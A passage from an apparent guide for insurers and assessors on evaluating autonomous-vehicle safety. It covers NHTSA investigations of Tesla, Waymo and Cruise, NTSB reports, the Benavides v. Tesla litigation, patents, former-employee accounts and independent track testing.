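- It asks Tesla to define "regressions", a measure that Tesla's engineers use often in their internal papers on performance.
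- It asks whether each car that crashed had a feature called "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

The question about the alert is the most useful to an outsider because NHTSA states the change as a fact. Tesla made the warning less conspicuous in the same year it started improving the system that triggers it. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms, and NHTSA separately asks for its data on those.

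"Radar Saves Us" needs more caution. NHTSA considers the document "particularly relevant" to how Tesla understood the limits of relying on cameras. But outsiders know only the title, which could belong to a formal safety analysis or to one engineer's argument for keeping radar. The title alone is not enough evidence to quote the document as an admission that Tesla knew its cars were unsafe.

Another request lists fifteen public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including a Tesla post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asks whether each one is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the system has. The statements are relevant to the defect because a driver who believes such a claim has less reason to take over in fog.

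NHTSA also asks Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, separated by car model and by whether FSD, another assistance feature or the driver was in control. With those figures, it could calculate crash rates that outsiders can't. It still couldn't calculate how often FSD crashes in fog or glare, because that requires the miles driven in poor visibility, and Tesla would report only total miles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a December letter to Waymo, comes closer to measuring exposure to the hazard by asking how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

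The documents also differ in which crashes they cover. The July letter covers crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the fifteen seconds before impact, while the General Order uses a thirty-second window. A count of crashes from this investigation will therefore not match a count from the federal crash file, even if both are complete.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have published them, and it has not announced a recall or an end to the case. An engineering analysis is normally the last stage before either outcome.

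### Delay and the price of not answering

NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, PE25012, shows that facts can take a long time to gather even when an allegation is simple. The agency knew of 58 incidents when it opened the case in October 2025. By 3 December, when it sent its questions, it knew of 80. The incidents included driving through red lights, entering the opposing lane and going straight from lanes marked for turning.

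The increase of 22 doesn't show that the software got worse. News of an investigation encourages people to report incidents from months earlier, and most of the 80 incidents came from complaints. To find out whether violations were becoming more common, an assessor would need the dates of the incidents and the monthly miles driven with FSD, both of which NHTSA requested.

NHTSA gave Tesla until 19 January 2026 to answer, then granted part of the extension Tesla requested. A company that gets an extension must still hand over whatever it has by the original date. But Tesla could keep changing the software in the meantime, so some of its answers would describe versions that few customers still used.

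The fines for not answering are smaller than they first appear. If NHTSA counted an ignored letter as one violation, the maximum fine of $27,874 a day would come to about $10 million a year, and the company would take nearly fourteen years to reach the $139 million cap. It would reach the cap in about seven months if NHTSA counted each of the 24 requests in the July letter separately. For a large carmaker, $10 million a year might cost less than a damaging disclosure. NHTSA can also seek a court order to answer, which is probably the stronger threat.

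### The Cybercab's certificate

The Cybercab inquiry, AQ26002, concerns certification rather than crashes. NHTSA opened it on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the first few cars into commercial service. Tesla had notified the agency that the cars met all applicable federal standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

The certificate covers only "applicable" standards. Suppose a standard sets requirements for a brake pedal, which the Cybercab lacks. Tesla could fit a pedal that meets them, ask NHTSA for an exemption, or conclude that the standard doesn't apply to a car without a pedal. In the last case, the certificate is valid only if Tesla's reading of the law is right.

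NHTSA opened the inquiry about as fast as it could under self-certification, and passengers were already using the cars by then. The audit query doesn't take the cars off the road or suggest that they drive badly, since the summary has no table of incidents. An insurer can still learn from it that the whole fleet could need a recall at once if NHTSA rejects Tesla's interpretation, which is a business risk separate from the risk of crashes.

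### What Cruise left out

NHTSA's powers are less useful if a company's answers are incomplete. The most important test so far is what Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, told regulators about a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

That night a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started a routine manoeuvre to pull out of traffic. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

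Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA, the California DMV and other agencies the next day. The DMV wrote in its later suspension order that the video it saw ended when the vehicle first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the whole video.

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's January 2024 report found that staff had intended to play the full video without describing what it showed. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in several of the meetings from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. More than a hundred Cruise employees had known about it before the meeting with the DMV. Cruise also showed journalists footage that ended before the dragging, and left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA under the General Order.

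The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, not from Cruise. It asked for the complete video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days. In November it recalled 950 cars and its chief executive resigned.

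Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in fines, a small sum for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

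Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive. For an assessor, the motive matters less than how the omission went unnoticed. Cruise gave officials a largely accurate account of the collision up to the first stop, but left out what happened next, and nothing in the account showed that anything was missing. The omission came out only because two agencies compared what they knew.

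Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. NHTSA has no such permit to withdraw, so a company that operates only in states without a permit system risks less by omitting information from its reports.

In its 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked for all video from thirty seconds before a collision until the end of the "crash event", which it defined to include any safety-relevant activity afterwards, such as the car reaching a stable stop. NHTSA didn't mention Cruise, but the same request would have required Cruise to include footage of the dragging. An insurer or a city investigating a crash can ask for the same footage, along with a police or fire department account to compare it with.

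### Waymo and the school buses

Despite its low crash rate, Waymo has had a specific, repeated fault around school buses, which its crash statistics did not reveal.

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation in October 2025, after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it near children who were getting off. The agency knew of one incident. It inferred from Waymo's mileage, about two million miles a week, that there were probably more, and it could not have done so without that figure.

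By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In an email, the director of the defects office asked Waymo whether it had a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided to file a recall on 2 December, two weeks after it had finished installing the fix.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company's software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and it then classified some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. Those cars moved to clear the road while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The fix was meant to keep cars stopped in that situation.

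Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour, all within about seven weeks, but no collisions, so the fault added nothing to its crash count. At two million miles a week, its cars received about one of these citations every 1.2 million miles, slightly more often than the one injury crash every 1.5 million miles or so implied by Waymo's published rate.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo said the remedy was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

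The fix may have worked even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. The actual totals would show whether the rate fell, but NHTSA has marked them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the opening summary, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but violations can go uncited.

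At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A recall report records what the company believed about a fault on the day it filed. Waymo's diagnosis may have been correct for the incidents it had studied but missed another way its cars could pass a stopped school bus.

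Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo has since announced two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and over people directing traffic by hand. An insurer pricing collision claims might reasonably give these faults little weight, but a school district deciding whether to ask robotaxis to stay away at pick-up time should weigh the bus fault heavily.

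### The separate work of the NTSB

The account of the remote assistant's mistake comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published by a different federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates selected accidents and incidents to find the probable cause and makes recommendations. It can't order a recall or fine a manufacturer. It reconstructs one event in detail, whereas NHTSA looks for a defect across a whole fleet.

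Its reports can therefore provide information that a count of incidents can't. In the Austin case, investigators had video evidence, and the bus had its own external cameras, so they didn't have to rely on Waymo's description alone. They found that six vehicles passed the bus, including five ordinary passenger vehicles. This suggests that people often break this law, which matters when comparing the software with human drivers, although it doesn't excuse the Waymo.

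The NTSB can also clear a system blamed in early reports. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The company takes part in these investigations as a formal party, as Waymo does in the school-bus case and in the NTSB investigation of the Santa Monica crash, which is running alongside NHTSA's. An assessor should treat a preliminary report as a reliable outline of events and wait for the final report before drawing conclusions about the cause.

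### How much weight to give a case, or the lack of one

An open investigation is weak evidence of a defect, because NHTSA can open one after a single news report. An upgrade to an engineering analysis is stronger evidence, since it means the agency has read the company's answers and still has concerns. A recall is even stronger evidence that a fault exists, but it doesn't reveal much about how dangerous the fault was. Counting cases is a poor way to compare companies. Waymo, for example, has had several partly because it has thousands of cars on public streets, where people film them.

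A company may have avoided investigation just because its cars have driven too few miles to attract one. Suppose a developer's cars had the same school-bus fault as Waymo's and drew citations at the same rate, one every 1.2 million miles. After 380,000 miles, the unsupervised distance Tesla claimed for its robotaxis in July 2026, there would be about a three-in-four chance that the cars had received no citations, leaving NHTSA with nothing to investigate despite the fault.

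Investigations also tend to come late. In the poor-visibility case, two years and seven months passed between the fatal crash and the letter asking for monthly mileage. Any finding will mostly concern software that Tesla has since replaced, so an assessor judging the current release will have to ask whether the newer software addressed the fault.

A staff shortage probably makes this worse. Reuters reported in mid-2025 that NHTSA was losing more than a quarter of its employees through a federal programme that paid people to leave. The opening summaries for the Waymo school-bus case, the Cybercab and the school-zone petition each name a single investigator. Others may help, but the answers to a 24-part request can run to thousands of documents. If fewer people are available to open cases, a clean record at NHTSA is weaker evidence of safety than it was a few years ago.

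Because of redaction, outsiders may see that NHTSA asked a company for its monthly mileage but never see the mileage itself. Court files and former employees sometimes reveal what was redacted, but an insurer can ask the developer directly. NHTSA's information requests are public and were written by specialists who knew what to ask for, so an insurer can send the same questions to any developer that applies for cover, including one NHTSA has never investigated.

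## Patents, court records and former employees

A company's engineers usually learn of a weakness in its machines before outsiders do. Some of that knowledge becomes public because companies describe problems in patents, courts force them to hand over documents, and former employees talk to reporters. These sources seldom show how often a machine fails, but they can show what a company knew, when it knew it, and which records it keeps.

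### Searching a company's patents

The *claims* at the end of a patent define what the applicant wants to own. The longer *description* explains the invention and often the problem behind it, so an assessor looking for hazards should start there. A search takes five steps:

1. List every name the company files under. Cruise filed as GM Cruise Holdings, for example, and many of Waymo's patents began as Google's. The US patent office's assignment records show most transfers between companies.
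2. Search for the inventors by name, which can turn up filings under a subsidiary's name that the list missed.
3. Sort the filings by function, such as perception, remote control, fallback (what the machine does when something fails) and, for robots, limits on force. Classification codes help. B60W 50/02 covers keeping a vehicle safe when its control system fails, and B25J 19/06 covers safety devices on robot arms.
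4. Read how each description states the problem, then check whether the claims address it.
5. Date each invention by its earliest filing, since companies often file follow-up applications years later, and set that date against software releases, crashes and recalls.

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing date. An assessor searching in early December 2026 will therefore find few applications first filed after early June 2025, which was shortly before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin. A US applicant that doesn't file abroad can also ask the patent office not to publish the application before granting the patent.

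Even with this delay, a patent application can reveal a problem before a regulator does. Tesla began work on its update for poor camera visibility on 28 June 2024, but NHTSA disclosed this only in March 2026. If Tesla had applied for a patent that day, the application would have appeared in late December 2025, almost three months before NHTSA's disclosure.

In May 2016, before its car project became Waymo, Google obtained a patent on a strong adhesive for the front of a car. A pedestrian hit by the car would stick to it instead of being thrown onto the road or into the path of another vehicle. Google explained that cars would still sometimes hit people while collision-avoidance technology was being developed.

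An assessor can conclude from the patent that, by the filing date, Google's engineers had identified the hazard of a second impact after a car hits a pedestrian and had thought of a remedy. The patent doesn't show that the adhesive works or that Google ever put it on a car. The hazard isn't specific to Google's software, since any car can throw a pedestrian. An insurer who has read the patent could reasonably ask any robotaxi company what its cars do after a collision, because a Cruise car dragged a woman it had just hit.

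The number of patents a company holds is a poor measure of its safety. US law doesn't require an inventor to build a working version, and companies file some patents defensively, to stop rivals from owning an idea or to have something to trade in a dispute. Other companies file few patents because filing would publish their trade secrets, such as the exact conditions in which a robot stops, so a company with no patents on fallback systems may still have a good one. Patent lawyers also have reason to leave out a client's own faults, because an injured person's lawyer could quote the patent. They often describe the problem an invention solves as a weakness of "existing systems" instead.

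### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

Lawsuits can produce more specific evidence because in *discovery*, the stage before trial, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The best-known example involving driving automation is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo. He pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles an hour on a road where Autopilot would otherwise have kept it to 45. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

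The dispute over evidence was about a *snapshot*, a package of data that a Tesla compiles after a crash and sends to the company. Tesla can turn it into a video showing what the car detected and what it planned to do. The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, began asking for crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers, found some camera footage and logs but no snapshot, and concluded the car had never sent one.

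In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla had the data all along, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked the judge to rule against it without a trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused. She was not persuaded that Tesla had acted wilfully, but she called its failure to find the data negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

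Testimony at the trial left the cause of the data loss unclear. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that an Autopilot engineer and manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. But a law firm's summary of a Law360 story says the manager of the Autopilot team called the loss probably accidental and admitted he couldn't explain it. An assessor can safely attribute no more than negligence to Tesla here. Still, the case shows that a company can sincerely deny having data that is on its own servers.

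The case also shows why someone should secure the machine itself. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a thumb drive of data and told him it was corrupted. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that switching on the Autopilot computer could start software updates that put the snapshot at risk. The hacker who found the data worked from a forensic copy and needed only minutes. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't do the same with a car that crashed today. An insurer investigating a serious crash should have an independent specialist copy the computers before anyone powers them on, and should ask the company to preserve its own copy of the data.

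### What the recovered data showed

In the video made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour, or 91 feet per second, it would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. A car braking hard on a dry road, decelerating at about 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, needs roughly 160 feet to stop from that speed. Immediate automatic braking might have stopped the car just in time, and would at least have made the impact much milder.

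The plaintiffs also said that the radar had detected the Tahoe more than 350 feet away, which would have left 3.8 seconds and plenty of room to stop. But their expert had not firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated, and Tesla's lawyer used the same video to argue that an attentive driver had time to react. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds.

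More facts are on record in the same court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what could go to the jury. Judge Bloom listed facts that were not materially in dispute and noted where the two sides disagreed. Such a list is much better evidence than a *complaint*, the document that opens a lawsuit, which contains only one side's allegations. Among the facts in it:

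- The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes.
- In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot cut him off for inattention. He often parked briefly to reset it and carried on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.
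- The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane county roads like this one anyway.
- In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

Some of the undisputed facts favoured Tesla. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign and crash, and McGee testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road.

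The strikeouts are probably the most useful of these facts to an insurer. They don't appear in the federal crash file, and few outsiders would have known that Tesla recorded them for each driver. An insurer can now ask any maker of a Level 2 system how many of its drivers ignore repeated warnings and what it does about those drivers.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. It awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict and said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

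Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues in a supporting brief that Florida law rules out punitive damages in this case because Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla had worked to reduce misuse, and the driver was mostly to blame. It also points out that the case went to the jury on *strict liability*, which requires a defective product but no proof of fault, and that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's conduct. In a separate brief, several business groups object that the award rests on today's industry standards instead of those of 2019, according to a summary by NetChoice, one of the groups. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association also signed that brief, so part of the insurance industry sides with Tesla on this question.

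The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling appears to have followed. Punitive damages make up 82% of the award, so Tesla could avoid paying most of it and still be held partly responsible for the crash. The outcome matters less to an assessor than to Tesla, because the data and the undisputed facts will remain on record even if Tesla wins. But they concern Level 2 software from 2019, so they are only indirect evidence about FSD or Tesla's robotaxis today.

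### Why most court evidence stays hidden

Much of what a company hands over in discovery never becomes public. Judges commonly issue a *protective order* that lets each side mark documents as confidential and bars the other from sharing them outside the case. Some of this material becomes public when a party uses it in open court. A judge can also seal filings and rulings, as Judge Bloom did with her order on the missing snapshot. That order is now public, so an assessor should recheck old cases for unsealed documents.

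A settlement before trial can keep the evidence private permanently. Benavides Leon's sister and Angulo say they turned down a confidential offer of "a lot of money" from Tesla because they wanted the public to know what had happened. By August 2025 Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial and won two in court. A year later it settled another suit before trial, over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). A company has the most reason to settle when its documents look bad, so the settled cases may contain worse evidence than the ones that reach trial.

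Class actions can also force a company to hand over internal documents, but they have become harder to use. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California sue as a class over the company's self-driving claims (*Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, Claims Journal, 2026). A customer suing alone to recover the price of some software would rarely be able to justify the cost of fighting for those documents.

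Even a court order may not produce the evidence quickly. Another Florida suit involves Tesla's test records, apparently of impacts to the underside of its cars, not of driving software. The judge had ordered Tesla to produce documents in September and November 2023. Electrek reported that in June 2025 Tesla's lawyers wrote that the company "did not locate any" test incident reports, a statement the judge later called "not credible". Six weeks later, Tesla produced 123,000 pages of reports, photos, videos and other test documents. The judge found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded his orders, according to CleanTechnica (2025). That finding is much more serious than the one in *Benavides*, and an assessor should not treat the two cases as a single story about Tesla hiding crash data.

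Other companies in this field besides Tesla have faced sanctions over evidence. The self-driving company WeRide sued former insiders and a rival, AllRide, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted its request for sanctions over the alleged destruction of evidence (*Order Granting Motion for Sanctions*). Suits between competitors are worth searching as well as injury cases, because rivals know which technical documents to ask for. Courts can sometimes presume that missing evidence would have hurt whoever withheld it, but outsiders, who lack a court's powers, should be slower to do so.

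Federal court files are available through PACER, an online system that charges by the page, and many rulings are free on the government's govinfo site. An assessor short of time should start with rulings on summary judgment, expert witnesses and sanctions, because judges have to describe the evidence to decide these matters.

### Nine labellers and an engineer

Former employees can describe things that no court has forced a company to disclose. For its May 2026 investigation, Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla *data labellers* and a former self-driving engineer. Labellers watch video from customers' cars, mark what it shows, and pass problems to engineers. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions.

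| What they described | Number of former employees |
|---|---|
| Clips that regularly showed FSD speeding | 5 |
| Teams working on FSD's trouble recognising school buses | 5 |
| Special preparation that made public displays look more capable than the technology was | 4 |
| Cars hitting animals without braking | 3 |
| A team that reviewed near misses with pedestrians | 3 |
| Clips of cars nearly hitting children | 2 |
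| Clips of cars failing to avoid construction zones | 2 |
| A car doing 60 miles an hour in a 25 zone | 1 |

Seven of the nine labellers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. They knew the clips first-hand but knew little about how rare such events were. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a day and nearly hits a pedestrian once every million miles. It will generate 10 near-miss clips a day. A labeller who spends every shift watching them will think the software fails constantly, and would think much the same if the fleet had driven ten times as far to produce them. Tesla's labellers also saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, so they may have missed the worst failures as well as most of the uneventful driving.

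The workers' accounts would be stronger with documents, because Reuters did not see the videos and its readers have to rely on the workers' memories. The workers said one car hit a concrete wall at a freeway exit, but they couldn't tell from the footage whether anyone was hurt. An assessor who hears a similar account should ask for dates, software versions and the names of internal projects, which a regulator could use to request the videos.

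Motive is harder to judge. The labellers described monotonous work, low pay and high turnover, any of which might cause a grudge. The engineer, who had reviewed Tesla's crash data for years, dismissed its safety claims as "bullshit". That opinion carries some weight because researchers working independently found serious flaws in Tesla's published statistics. A whistleblower who sues, as one did over Figure AI's robots, has money at stake but must make specific allegations that the company can contest in court.

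Agreement between sources counts for less if they could have influenced each other. Five people from one company may have watched the same clips or discussed them. Agreement with an outside source is more convincing, and some of the labellers' accounts match problems that others found separately. NHTSA is investigating FSD's failures in sun glare, and a technology-safety group called the Dawn Project aired videos of FSD failing to stop for school buses. The claim about a car driving 60 mph in a 25 mph zone comes from only one person and should stay out of a published finding unless someone can confirm it.

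A claim can also look confirmed when it has only been repeated. The two senators' June letter to NHTSA, released by the Office of Senator Markey, refers to "repeated incidents" in a list that begins with a Tesla crashing into a concrete wall. Reuters had described one such crash. The letter cites Reuters as its source, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence about what the labellers saw.

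Former employees' accounts of Tesla's preparations in Austin are more useful for judging its robotaxis than the crash clips. They said that Tesla filmed the service area for months, and that its Utah labelling staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch. One said the company had trained the cars on particular manoeuvres on particular streets. Elon Musk had said the system needed no high-precision local maps. If the employees are right, a good record in Austin would be weaker evidence of how the same software would perform in a city that Tesla had prepared for less thoroughly.

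They also said that two large screens in the Utah office showed how many miles FSD drove between interventions by the driver. One of them said the figure "would go up and down like the stock market", without steady improvement. Outsiders can't check this account, but it suggests that Tesla tracks a figure close to the one that California's disengagement rule never captured for FSD. An insurer or regulator can therefore ask Tesla for that specific figure.

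### Securities filings and job advertisements

Public companies must tell investors about material risks, and misleading statements can lead to fraud claims. Tesla shareholders filed such a suit in Texas in August 2025, citing the *Benavides* verdict. Lawyers therefore check an annual report more carefully than a chief executive's social media posts. Much of the risk section is standard wording that hardly changes, so the best way to read it is to compare it with the previous year's and look for additions, such as a new investigation or a newly acknowledged limit on the technology. Private companies publish far less, and a subsidiary such as Zoox may barely appear in its parent's accounts.

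Job advertisements show what a company plans to do and where. An advertisement for remote operators on night shifts in Dallas would suggest that the company expects its machines to need human help there after dark. It wouldn't show how often the machines need help, or whether the company ever filled the jobs. Companies take advertisements down, so an assessor should save dated copies.

### News reports as a measure of safety

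Several public databases collect news stories about harm involving AI. They are good for finding cases, but they can be a poor guide to what happens on the road. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed this by comparing monthly totals of automated-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on the media, with the collisions that companies had to report to the California DMV.

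The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. One series therefore accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted each month into phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the media data and once using the state's. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while companies reported collisions to California in every month.

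Part of the mismatch arises because the media series covers crashes outside California and includes Teslas under human supervision, which the state's reports leave out. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, although its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but even if these problems were corrected, a month without news stories could still have had crashes.

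Abraham and colleagues learned more from the database by reading the stories than by counting them. From the news reports alone, they could tell when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise stopped. An assessor should also read the stories to find a crash, then look for the police report or lawsuit about it. Anyone counting should count incidents rather than articles, because the 75 incidents in the full data set generated 565 news reports.

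## Testing vehicles without the company's help

Complaints, court files and news stories cover only the failures that someone noticed and wrote down. An assessor can also produce new evidence by testing or watching the vehicles. The options depend mainly on whether the company sells the vehicle, offers rides in it or only tests it.

### What an outsider can get hold of

| | Car on sale | Robotaxi | Test truck |
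|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Buy, rent or borrow one | Ride in it, film it or watch it from the street | Watch it from the roadside |
| What the tester chooses | Scenario, speed, weather and number of runs | Route and time of the trip | Place and time of observation |
| Main costs | Car, software, closed track, targets and trained drivers | Fares and observers' time | Cameras and observers' time |
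| Main limit | An update can make the result out of date | The tester can't safely stage a hazard | The tester can't see whether the software or a person is driving |

A tester buying a car should get it from an ordinary dealer without saying why, because a manufacturer could specially prepare a car it lends. The software can add a lot to the price. Tesla charges about $9,000 for its assisted driving package, while BYD and Xiaomi include similar features free, according to Pakistan Today's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test*.

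Robotaxi and truck developers that publish no safety data often don't sell vehicles to the public, so outsiders can only ride in the vehicles or watch them. Robots have their own testing standards, but the calculations below for small tests apply to them too.

### How a track test works

A track test needs a scenario, a target, a speed, a number of runs and a rule for what counts as a pass. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, sets these out for Level 2 systems in its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026).

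One of its scenarios is a *cut-in*, in which a dummy car moves into the lane of the car under test. In the fastest version, the test car travels at 120 km/h and the dummy at 70 km/h. When the dummy cuts in, the cars are about 7 metres apart, half a second from impact. Full braking can't remove a 50 km/h difference in that distance, so a car that avoids the crash by braking must have started to react earlier.

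The car gets one point for avoiding the collision, or half a point for cutting the impact speed by more than 30 km/h. If it doesn't avoid the crash, it can still earn a quarter of a point by warning the driver more than 1.5 seconds beforehand.

Some of the other tests need little equipment. In one, the driver sets the system to 80 km/h on an empty track, says "hands off" for the camera and lets go of the wheel. The test ends when the car stops, the warnings end, the system switches off or the driver reaches the end of the track. In another, the tester covers one of the car's cameras while the system is on. The car earns most of the points if the system switches off within two minutes, and the rest if it also displays a warning.

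The covered-camera test is a rough check for the kind of fault NHTSA is investigating in FSD's handling of glare and fog. But a covered lens is easier to detect than glare, so a car could pass this test and still have the fault.

Euro NCAP asks manufacturers to predict how their cars will perform. If a manufacturer provides no predictions, the laboratory runs every collision scenario instead of a selection. The test takes longer without the company's help, but the company can't prevent it.

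A company's refusal to help is a bigger obstacle if its system works only on roads in its map, because the system may not switch on at a test track. Euro NCAP recommends that the manufacturer set up the test car to treat the laboratory's track as a highway. An outsider can't do that and may have to test the system on public roads, where staging a hazard is dangerous and usually illegal.

### What recent programmes found

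IIHS rates how well Level 2 systems keep drivers attentive, not how well they drive. For a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, and stop the car if the driver ignores its warnings. Of the first 14 systems, IIHS rated Lexus's Teammate acceptable, two others marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's, Autopilot and FSD (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings*, 2024).

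Euro NCAP gives two scores. *Assistance Competence* measures how well the system assists the driver and how well it keeps them engaged, and equals the lower of those two results. A car that steers very well but lets its driver's attention wander therefore gets a low Assistance Competence score. *Safety Backup* measures how well the system avoids collisions and copes with blocked sensors or an unresponsive driver.

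In June 2025 Euro NCAP graded the assisted driving systems of nine cars, rating four "very good", two "good" and three "moderate" (*Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, 2025). The Porsche Macan scored 85% for Assistance Competence and 92% for Safety Backup. Tesla's Model S, running Autopilot, scored 30% and 94%. Euro NCAP objected to Autopilot's name and marketing, and to its steering, which resisted the driver and then switched off when overridden.

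The largest media test took place in China in July 2025. The state broadcaster CCTV and Dongchedi, a car website backed by TikTok's owner ByteDance, closed a highway and put 36 cars through six dangerous scenarios. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X passed five of the six, the best result. The Denza Z9GT and the Aito M9, both from Chinese brands, each failed three. The Model 3 did much better than the other cars at spotting a construction barrier and getting around broken-down vehicles, according to TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025).

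The figure of 216 in Electrek's headline "36 cars, 216 crashes" (*Chinese real-world self-driving test*, 2025) is almost certainly the number of runs, because 36 cars in six scenarios make exactly 216 runs and some cars passed some scenarios. Dongchedi also ran an urban test with 26 cars, nine scenarios and 234 runs, according to Davidson's *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* (2025). Tesla came top again, though Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* says it was "not without issue". Dongchedi does not appear to have run a comparable test in 2026.

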